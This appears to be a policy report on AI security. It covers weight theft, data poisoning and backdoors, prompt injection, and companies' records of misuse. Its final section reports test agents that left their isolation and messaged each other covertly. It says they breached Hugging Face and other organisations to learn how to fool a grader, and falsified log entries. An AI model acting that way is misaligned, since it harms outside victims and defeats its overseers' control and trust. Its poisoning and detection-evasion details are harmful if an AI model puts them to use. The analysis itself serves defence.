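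Protecting a model's weights is not enough if an adversary can learn how to build their own model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques behind AI progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Knowledge of these techniques can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts consulted for the paper rated getting it through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including the least capable (OC1).

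Weights are easier to protect because they are stored in a few places and take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand operations at the matching level of the OC scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is a first version of a standard for the top level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach it. Banerjee and Aarne say that stopping OC5 operations still involves unsolved research problems, so it would be unwise to assume that any developer could keep its weights from a leading state that made stealing them a top priority.

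### Changing the model

An attacker can alter a model to make it perform worse, which Banerjee and Aarne call sabotage, or to make it serve the attacker, which they call subversion. They think sabotage is unlikely for now because AI isn't yet central to weapons development and ordinary performance tests would probably reveal it.

Subversion is harder to detect. The mildest form is a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because only a test that contains the trigger will reveal it. A model with a secret loyalty would need no trigger. It would work for the attacker in any situation and adapt its methods to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most severe long-term threat, but wrote that models at the time still lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence for it.

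Part of that concession may stop being true. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses in some evaluations indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. A secretly loyal model would need to recognise tests so that it could behave well during them, but that ability alone is far from enough for it to scheme for a foreign government.

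The easiest way to alter a model is through public data. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet (pre-training), and then on smaller, mostly private datasets that shape its behaviour (post-training). An attacker can put documents online and hope that a developer collects them, that they pass the filters and that later training doesn't undo their effect. The attacker can't control any of this but doesn't need access to the company, so even an OC1 attacker could try.

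Anthropic's researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The number stayed roughly constant as the models grew, so the poison became a smaller and smaller share of the data. Banerjee and Aarne work out what this means for filtering:

1. At an average of 1,150 tokens each, 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens.
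2. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker must plant 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens.
3. A model with 5 trillion parameters might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the poison would still be only about three parts in a million.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than the largest one tested. The small share also makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents without anyone noticing. Still, the argument shows that even a very good filter cannot guarantee protection. Stricter filters throw away more harmless text, which makes the model worse.

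At least one case has been claimed outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, reportedly working alone, placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne's source for this claim is an article that Pliny co-wrote.

Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access, but it gives the attacker more control. The attacker can study the filters, and companies may check private data less carefully than text from the internet. Anthropic used post-training to create the sleeper agents described earlier, and the data contained the trigger in plain text. Newer methods leave less evidence in the data. In one experiment, Phantom Transfer, a language model given exact details of the attack still failed to pick out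 the poisoned examples. In another, models learned a backdoor by generalising from data that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

An attacker could also replace the finished weights with an altered copy. The developer can detect this with a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file's contents change. A checksum doesn't reveal poisoning, because the model is already poisoned when the developer finishes training it and records the checksum as genuine.

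Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They rate both insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to try, but think terrorists are less likely to succeed. They mostly dismiss criminal gangs, who can make money more easily from ransomware or stolen data. Among insiders, they worry particularly about executives, because a chief executive who wanted a company's models to be secretly loyal to him might be able to override the security controls and explain his unusual access as a business need.

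### Taking control of a running agent

An attacker can hijack an agent without changing the model, by redirecting a system that already has permission to read email, run code or make payments. The attacker can then do only as much damage as those permissions allow.

Prompt injection probably requires the fewest resources of any method. The attacker only needs to get the agent to read his instructions, so OC1 attackers can use it too. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments that organisations sent to NIST, in which respondents broadly agreed that prompt injection is the top threat to agents. Some respondents cited tests in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past it more than 90% of the time. Those tests involved determined testers and particular defences, so the figure doesn't measure how many agents criminals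 have hijacked.

The AI company Perplexity, the security firms CrowdStrike and Elastic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all argue for at least one fixed rule outside the model. For example, ordinary software could hold every payment to a new account until a person approves it, whatever the agent has read. CrowdStrike and Elastic sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also follows from the test results, because if attackers can usually persuade a model to do what they want, the limits have to be set by something they can't persuade.

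Stolen credentials let an attacker act in the agent's name. Access was stolen in the OpenCode leak of October 2026, although the reported losses were bills for other people's use of the models. An agent's own credentials would be worth more, because they give access to everything the agent can reach, such as customer records or a company's source code. The attacker does not have to be a state, since criminals at OC2 already buy stolen passwords.

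The attacker can also tamper with something the agent depends on, such as a software library, a connected tool or a supplier's service, and wait for victims to install it. A skilled individual might manage this with a small public software library, while tampering with hardware probably requires a state's resources. Attacks through suppliers are well established in ordinary computing, but the experts RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific routes, including tampering with the machine-learning supply chain, was very uncertain.

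In the worst case, agents at many organisations would install the same library or read the same planted text, and the attacker could use all of them at once against banks or utilities. Hijacking a model may also help an attacker steal it. RAND's list of ways to steal a model's weights includes prompts that make the machine hosting the model run the attacker's code.

### Why compromise needs a different risk model

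SaferAI's four-factor formula for expected harm suits misuse, where a criminal uses AI to attack one victim after another. A compromised system is already inside. Its owner has given it a login, files and authority, so the attacker may be able to skip the steps that made ransomware difficult, such as gaining an administrator's rights. An altered model also runs in many places at once. A rough formula for this case might be:

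expected yearly harm = chance of a successful compromise in a year × number of places the system runs × monthly harm in each place × months until somebody notices

The time to detection hardly matters for ransomware, since the victim soon receives a demand for money, but halving it for an altered model halves the harm. The average number of victims per year is also more misleading than usual for an altered model, because all the losses have one cause. A 1% yearly chance of harming 1,000 organisations averages ten victims a year, but there would be none in most years and 1,000 in a bad one.

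The last three factors are all very large in the opening scenario of Banerjee and Aarne's report. In late 2028, AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work and use that knowledge to poison public code. The company's next coding agent then introduces subtle flaws, but only into American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use it for nine months before anyone finds out, and then have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which code is safe.

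The scenario needs a lot to go right for the attackers. Banerjee and Aarne concede elsewhere that later training may remove poison introduced in pre-training. The flaws must also be rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, yet common enough to open important systems. These two requirements may be compatible, because the attackers, unlike the defenders, would know what kind of flaw to look for and could benefit even if the total number of flaws hardly rose.

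### A compromised model in a government agency

A less dramatic example shows why an owner might not notice that a model has been altered. Suppose an agency has 200 analysts who watch for ships that evade sanctions. Each uses a model to summarise 20 documents a day, for a total of 4,000 summaries a day, or a million in a 250-day working year. An adversary has poisoned the model so that it leaves out incriminating details whenever a document mentions one shipping company. This affects one document in a thousand, or four a day.

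The agency tested the model before buying it, but the tests didn't mention that company. The model runs on approved servers under an approved account and reads only files it has permission to read. There is no malware, no stolen password and no unusual transfer of data.

A supervisor compares 50 randomly chosen summaries a day with the original documents. Over a year, she will find about 12 of the sabotaged ones. But if the model also accidentally leaves out something important in 1% of summaries, she will find about 125 accidental omissions. Unless she notices that a dozen of the errors concern the same company, she will conclude only that the model is slightly unreliable.

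A bribed analyst could have corrupted only his own 20 summaries a day, and a colleague might have caught him. Here all the analysts rely on the same model, so a second opinion from a colleague doesn't help.

Banerjee and Aarne describe four kinds of defence, and this case shows where each might fail:

- Securing the developer's infrastructure would not have stopped an attacker who poisoned public data.
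- Auditing the data might have caught the poison, but only if the auditors could recognise it among trillions of tokens.
- Auditing the model from the outside would probably have missed the trigger. Examining its internal workings can often detect backdoors that such tests miss, though this is expensive for very large models and an attacker may design the backdoor to evade it.
- AI control, which treats the model as untrustworthy even after it has passed its tests, would limit it to narrow tasks and monitor what it does.

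Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped. They also suggest buying models from several developers so that staff can use one to check another. That looks like the most practical protection in this example, because a second developer's model would be unlikely to omit the same facts about the same company unless both models had trained on the same poisoned text.

### Detecting, containing and reconstructing an incident

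NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents drew more than 400 participants. Several speakers discussed attacks on AI systems, and their abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity and Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services both argued that the usual cycle of preparing, detecting, containing and recovering still applies to AI, but that each phase has to change.

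Ordinary monitoring can miss a prompt injection, so participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", according to ExecutiveGov. The term roughly means records of what an agent does between receiving an instruction and acting on it. Such records could be very useful after a prompt injection, since they might show the agent turning from its task to the planted instruction. They would help less in the shipping case if the model left the details out without any visible reasoning about them.

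Containment usually means disconnecting the infected machine. That may not stop an agent that can reach many tools and services, so responders also have to revoke its credentials and permissions everywhere. Saul described choices responders may face, such as stopping an agent mid-task, reverting to an earlier version of the model, or cutting off a knowledge base that other systems depend on. In the shipping case, switching the model off would send 200 analysts back to reading every document in full. Reverting to an earlier version would help only if that version were clean, and it might have been trained on the same text.

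Agencies need to make these choices in advance. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants also warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can react.

Investigators often can't reproduce an incident, so Lambros argued that they need a "reproducibility envelope" captured beforehand, which would presumably include the exact model version, its settings and its input. James Perry, who leads incident response at CrowdStrike, pointed out that AI infrastructure is often short-lived and keeps no logs. Vendors may also hold some of the missing evidence, so participants asked for contracts that give customers audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and access to evidence.

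Keeping more records also creates a risk. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use, and protecting the sensitive information in them. If the shipping agency had kept every document and summary, it could have searched a year's work as soon as it suspected the company's name, but it would also have held an archive that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

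### Many demonstrations, few known disasters

Most of the evidence for tampering comes from experiments. In the DeepSeek case, users got past the model's safeguards, but Banerjee and Aarne report no serious harm as a result. They also think that the models available when they wrote were not capable of secret loyalties, that sabotage is unlikely for now and that most criminals have better ways to make money. An agency with a limited budget might reasonably worry about stolen passwords first.

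The usual reply is that successful tampering is hard to observe. RAND notes that most advanced hacking operations go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low.

The lack of publicly known attacks is weak evidence that none have happened if attacks rarely come to light. Suppose that adversaries have secretly altered five widely used models. If each case had a 10% chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance of hearing about none of them. If each had a 90% chance, the chance of hearing about none would be one in 100,000. Secrecy is therefore a convincing explanation for the lack of reports when a state has planted a backdoor and is saving it for a war. It's a much weaker explanation for criminals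 who hijack agents to steal money, because the victims would usually notice the loss. Even for states, this argument shows only that such attacks could be happening, and gives no reason to choose a high estimate over a low one.

Staging realistic attempts at tampering would provide better evidence than waiting for an attacker to make a mistake. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise such attempts, with intelligence agencies trying to break into AI companies' systems and specialist firms trying to poison models on separate test equipment. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used only publicly available tools to show how poorly defended American military networks and infrastructure were. Banerjee and Aarne also want voluntary NIST standards that cover theft and tampering together, a centre where AI companies and security agencies can share threat intelligence,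 and three government research programmes on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and controlling untrusted models.

Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure whether the exercises' test equipment would be realistic enough, or how to test the poisoning of pre-training data, since an attack on a real training run could ruin a very expensive model. They also want the results classified so that adversaries can't use them as a guide, and only anonymised lessons shared with the participating companies. The government might then learn how easy tampering is, but sceptics outside government would have little new evidence.

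## What companies have recorded of real misuse

Misuse leaves better records than tampering, because anyone who misuses a company's AI service has to send the company requests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have threat intelligence teams that look for attackers and publish some of what they find.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, is one very detailed record of misuse. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos.

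### From a suspicious account to a published case

Some of Anthropic's investigations start with its own classifiers, and others with outside tips. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous, and the company then looked into who had sent it. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped the company off about a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led to someone in Kenya who was mass-producing "grassroots" political posts.

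The team then looks for other accounts belonging to the same people. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. In another case, about 70 news sites that looked independent shared the same hosting, which let the investigators trace them all to a single account.

Investigators work out who is behind an account by comparing its targets and methods with those of known groups, and sometimes the users reveal this themselves. Iranian propagandists hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Anthropic states how confident it is in some of its conclusions. It has high confidence that officials of the United Arab Emirates were linked to one influence operation, but only low confidence that someone recruiting informants against Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

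Next, the company bans the accounts and trains its detection systems to recognise the same behaviour. It passes "indicators", such as web addresses and the names of malicious files, to other companies and to governments. The published report includes some of these indicators and gives each group a code beginning with GTG, for "generative threat group".

A ban doesn't necessarily end an operation. The people behind the virus request returned within days under new identities. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system runs a local model on local computers, so banning him had no effect on it.

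### What a company can't see

AI companies see more of an operation's planning than its results. Anthropic says it can't directly observe an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then depends on public sources and other companies' data. It knows that engineers in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, because they returned within hours to ask Claude what had gone wrong; they would have had less reason to mention a successful test.

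Anthropic sees only the work people do with Claude. A Chinese app studio that ran fake dating profiles used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. A Chinese researcher who was writing software to suppress air defences ran his own model alongside Claude. If he had used only his own model, no AI company would have known about him.

Some customers' contracts forbid the provider from keeping their prompts, and attackers exploit these customers' services too. The virus researchers reached Claude partly through one of these services.

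### Seven kinds of harm

Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas. The table gives one example of each.

| Area | Example | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A lone French-speaking activist attacked European parties, media and think tanks | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence operations | A French advertising agency ran fake news sites | About 70 sites and at least 8,913 articles |
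| Surveillance | One consultant built Mali's phone-monitoring system | About 25 million SIM cards |
| Conventional weapons | A cell in Yemen wrote missile guidance software | One test firing, apparently a failure |
| Biological misuse | A scientist had Claude draft a grant application on poxviruses | Finished in about an hour |
| Scams and fraud | An app studio ran AI personas on dating apps | Over 4,700 personas and at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
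| Illicit distillation | Alibaba harvested Claude's answers to train its own models | Over 151 million exchanges in three months |

These figures measure different things. The first counts the 8,913 articles produced, and most of those the investigators identified drew little visible response from real readers. The second counts the 25 million SIM cards whose users a system could watch, not the people the Malian authorities have harmed with it.

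Anthropic describes uplift as the boost in capability from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". It judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Speed is how fast an operation moves, and some break-ins took only two to three hours. Scale is how much one operator can handle, and some handled dozens of victims at once. Depth seems to mean how far AI takes an attacker into systems or subjects he doesn't understand.

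Greater capability doesn't always lead to more harm, as the case of the fake news sites shows. AI made the articles very cheap to produce, but the agency still had no audience. The influence operations that reached the most real people already had a radio station or a state broadcaster. Distribution therefore seems to be the bottleneck for propaganda, and Claude did little to remove it.

Unlike the biology trial, these cases also have no comparison group, because nobody ran the Russian or ShinyHunters campaigns again without Claude. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is therefore the judgement of experienced investigators, not a measurement.

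### Two thousand login tokens in 34 hours

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic banned several groups of users it suspects of being affiliates. One affiliate broke into a company that provides software online and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers.

The affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for Microsoft's cloud accounts, covering more than 40 organisations. A login token proves that a user has already signed in, so a thief who has one may not need the password. Not counting the original break-in, the copying took about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate attack, affiliates went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

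Not every large number in the case is due to AI. A French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used TruffleHog, a conventional scanning program, to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Claude may have helped build and run the system, but criminals could have searched apps in bulk without its help.

The affiliates also claimed they could remotely change the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. This unverified claim is the closest the case comes to the attacks on power grids discussed earlier.

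### Russian espionage with a self-repairing toolkit

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator whose targets and methods fit Russian state espionage, and links the operator to a group that other investigators call Midnight Blizzard. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers.

Its most important innovation was a loop for keeping malware hidden:

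1. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware.
2. If one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware.
3. They repeated this until nothing detected it, then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use.

Security firms have long relied on new detection rules to slow attackers down. If agents can get around a rule faster than a firm can write and distribute it, each rule takes more of the defenders' time than the attackers'. Anthropic says this is possible "at least in theory", but doesn't claim that ordinary detection has stopped working.

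The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on more than half a million companies. It also copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. People still chose the targets and adjusted the automated workflows when necessary.

SaferAI's simulated experts answered that AI might hinder skilled spies. The Russian group used AI at every stage, which suggests that this answer was wrong or is now out of date. But a state intelligence service can hire more people, so it might have stolen much of the same material without AI.

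### Students looking for unknown flaws

In another case, more directly relevant to computer worms, Anthropic investigated a group in Changsha, China, that included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job. The group set up agents to take apart the software of security products and network devices, guess where the flaws were, write exploits and test them on copies in a laboratory. One of these workflows identified more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month, and the group had working exploits for several families of devices.

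The Changsha case suggests that less experienced people are starting to develop exploits with AI. It doesn't show that they can produce the elite exploits that Halstead and Righetti think a major worm would need. "Possible" flaws may turn out to be useless, and an exploit for one manufacturer's office equipment probably wouldn't work on enough systems for such a worm to spread widely.

Anthropic thinks commentators focus too much on exploits, and that the greater risk is AI speeding up every part of an attack. Most of the criminal cases it has recorded support this, because the attackers got in with stolen passwords, known flaws or phishing. But thieves need only some of their targets to be careless, while a fast-spreading worm needs a way into millions of machines. Finding one could remain a bottleneck for worms even if ordinary crime becomes much easier.

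### Five biological cases

The biological cases are the hardest to interpret because the research could serve medicine or weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's own claim is much weaker. It describes the people involved as working scientists, does not assert that they intended harm, and withholds their names, institutions and countries.

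The blocked grant application concerned the chikungunya virus, and a military institute was to carry out the work. The request came through a platform that gives life scientists covert access to American models in countries where Anthropic offers no service. When Claude refused requests, the platform's developers arranged to send them to a competitor's model. They also wrote a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

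In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined the work to two of its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that those models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted the poxvirus application. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. The classifiers blocked little of that work because they mainly exist to stop novices from making known weapons.

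The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search gives a better sense of proportion than the five selected cases.

Anthropic concludes that state-linked scientists routinely get around its controls, but it does not conclude that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. That seems right on the evidence it gives. The cases show that trained scientists want AI's help, but nobody can tell how much it helped them without knowing what they would have achieved on their own. The chikungunya case also suggests that one company's refusals may only send a determined user elsewhere, so the protection depends on the least restrictive model that is capable enough for the task.

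### Stolen access to AI

Several groups in Anthropic's report also stole access to AI. Some sold it, and the French-speaking activist ran his whole campaign on stolen keys for a month.

A Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel-booking sites got keys for several AI companies through prompt injection. He planted instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing, and the system revealed its credentials, which included the keys. He then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

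This case is useful because most evidence about prompt injection comes from experiments, whereas here a criminal used it against a real company and got what he needed for further attacks. He stole customers' keys rather than Anthropic's own secrets, so the case provides little evidence about how well the company protects its weights.

### Illicit distillation

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. It is a standard method that companies often use on their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when another developer does it secretly, without permission and on an industrial scale. The company accuses seven Chinese developers of this and calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured.

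According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained three versions of its Qwen models on the results. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another.

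Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. The forwarded requests included customers' secrets, and one from DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

For worst-case research, the main concern is that a model distilled from another may learn its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says it found in its own experiments that distilled models can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. If so, distillation is a partial substitute for stealing weights. RAND lists it as a way to steal a model, while Anthropic counts it as misuse, so anyone combining their figures should check how each classifies distillation.

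The count of 151 million exchanges doesn't measure how much Qwen improved. Some may have been useless for training, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work on its models. A developer might gain more from a modest number of well-chosen exchanges than from a huge number of poor ones.

Anthropic also competes with the developers it accuses, but its claims have some outside support. unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) reports that the NSA, the FBI and CISA had already accused six Chinese firms of extracting abilities from American models since late 2024. Five of the six, including Alibaba, are also on Anthropic's list. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. The American agencies are hardly neutral either, and may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them.

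### How Google's and OpenAI's findings compare

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared two days before Anthropic's report and has similar findings on hacking. CyberInsider reports that one criminal used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. According to SecurityWeek, a Chinese state-linked group was experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them.

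Google has also seen people trading stolen AI access. Prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. In one intrusion, an attacker used a leaked token to set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account, so that the victim would pay for them. In November, Google said attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

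OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), stresses that attackers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several models at different stages of an operation. The cases include romance scams, fake legal services and influence campaigns. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) notes that these follow long-standing tactics.

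The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic also says that none of the attacks it describes depended on an entirely new technique. All three companies found people doing familiar things with less labour, and none found a disaster on the scale that worst-case researchers study. OpenAI's report is also seven months older, and its case studies are mostly scams and propaganda, for which an AI agent that can break into networks is not much use.

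A more important difference is where the companies get their evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly see their own users. Google sees Gemini's users too, but it also owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for victims, and it drew on Mandiant's cases for its May report. Investigators at a victim's site can see what the attackers took, even if the attackers used another company's model. But they may not be able to tell how much of the work an AI did, which is easier to see in the attacker's conversations with it.

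Google described a much smaller distillation problem in February. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google had tracked over 100,000 prompts meant to copy Gemini's reasoning. Google blamed such attempts on private companies and researchers around the world, not state hacking groups. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba alone are more than a thousand times higher. However, the two companies may count differently, and the campaigns Anthropic describes took place later, so the gap doesn't show that people try to copy Claude a thousand times more often than Gemini.

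### What changed in a year

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had AI carry out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic had found AI being used this way in every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone activist. This is partly because anyone can download ready-made software, such as PentAGI, for running AI agents that carry out attacks.

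Google's descriptions are harder to turn into a trend. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse" because attackers were using malware that used AI to change its behaviour. Three months later, according to ITPro, Google said hacking groups had not yet achieved a "paradigm shift". In the title of its November 2026 report, Google said agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". These statements may all be true, but it is hard to tell from the headlines alone how much had changed.

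One activist getting into 14 organisations is good evidence that small attackers can now run broad campaigns with AI. It is much weaker evidence of how fast these campaigns are growing in number, because companies are also getting better at detecting them.

### Can anyone check these reports?

Critics complain that the companies choose their most striking cases. Anthropic agrees that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and says it picked the most notable and novel ones. This selection is reasonable if the aim is to warn other defenders, but it makes the cases unsuitable for estimating how common such attacks are.

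Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. This sample is better evidence than a few selected cases, but it leaves out anyone the company failed to catch, and those people may be the most skilled.

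Another complaint is that companies gain from appearing vigilant and from making their models sound powerful. Some of Anthropic's conclusions do suit the company. It presents rivals as thieves and says that Fable's safeguards drove one of them to weaker models. It found no hacking with Mythos, but the general public couldn't use Mythos. Google sells security services, so alarming findings may bring it customers.

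But Anthropic also reports embarrassing failures. In one case, Claude helped Chinese security officials across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In another, it refused a request but complied when the user tried again. A company that cared only about its image would probably have left these out. Their inclusion suggests to me that the reports aren't simply advertising, though Anthropic may still have chosen cases that favour it.

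The hardest complaint to answer is that outsiders usually can't check the claims. The National (2026) quotes an X user who accused the media of repeating Anthropic's unverifiable statements without asking questions. Some claims can be checked, though. In July, Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian group used, journalists had reported on one of the surveillance vendors in 2023, and anyone can compare Claude's text with articles that Russian state media published.

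Outside evidence of this kind can confirm that an operation existed and sometimes who ran it, but not that AI agents did "nearly all" of the work in the token theft, because only Anthropic and the attackers have the conversations that contain the evidence for that. AI's share of the work matters more to worst-case researchers than to most readers, because the researchers want to know what the same attackers could have done without AI.

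## When agents under test acted on real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. These events are control incidents rather than misuse or compromise, because no criminal had asked the agents to do this and nobody had stolen or tampered with the models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

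In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face.

Those counts come from an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a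 public model but was run here without its cyber filters.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags by cheating and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to check how they had got each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

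On 11 and 12 July the agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on the 19th, almost a week after Hugging Face had detected the agents. By then its agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

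OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought down an internal service. Security staff rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and testing resumed even though the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it has improved its monitors with hindsight, so this may overstate how well its July system would have done.

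Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in, even though their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One agent hesitated over harming real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." OpenAI had trained some models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and it thinks this habit carried over to agents that should have been working alone.

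### How far METR's findings can be trusted

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from the report, although the team says it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues admit they were conscious that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

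The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and one of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The team noticed no lies in its analysis but can't rule them out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the team found were small, obvious experiments that seemed intended to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

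The scale of the incident seems well established because the messages survive. Claims about the agents' motives are less certain because they rely largely on one AI's reading of what other AIs wrote. But staff at Hugging Face, which was the target of the attack, reached a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

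### Three organisations breached from Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. By 30 July Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed a break-in.

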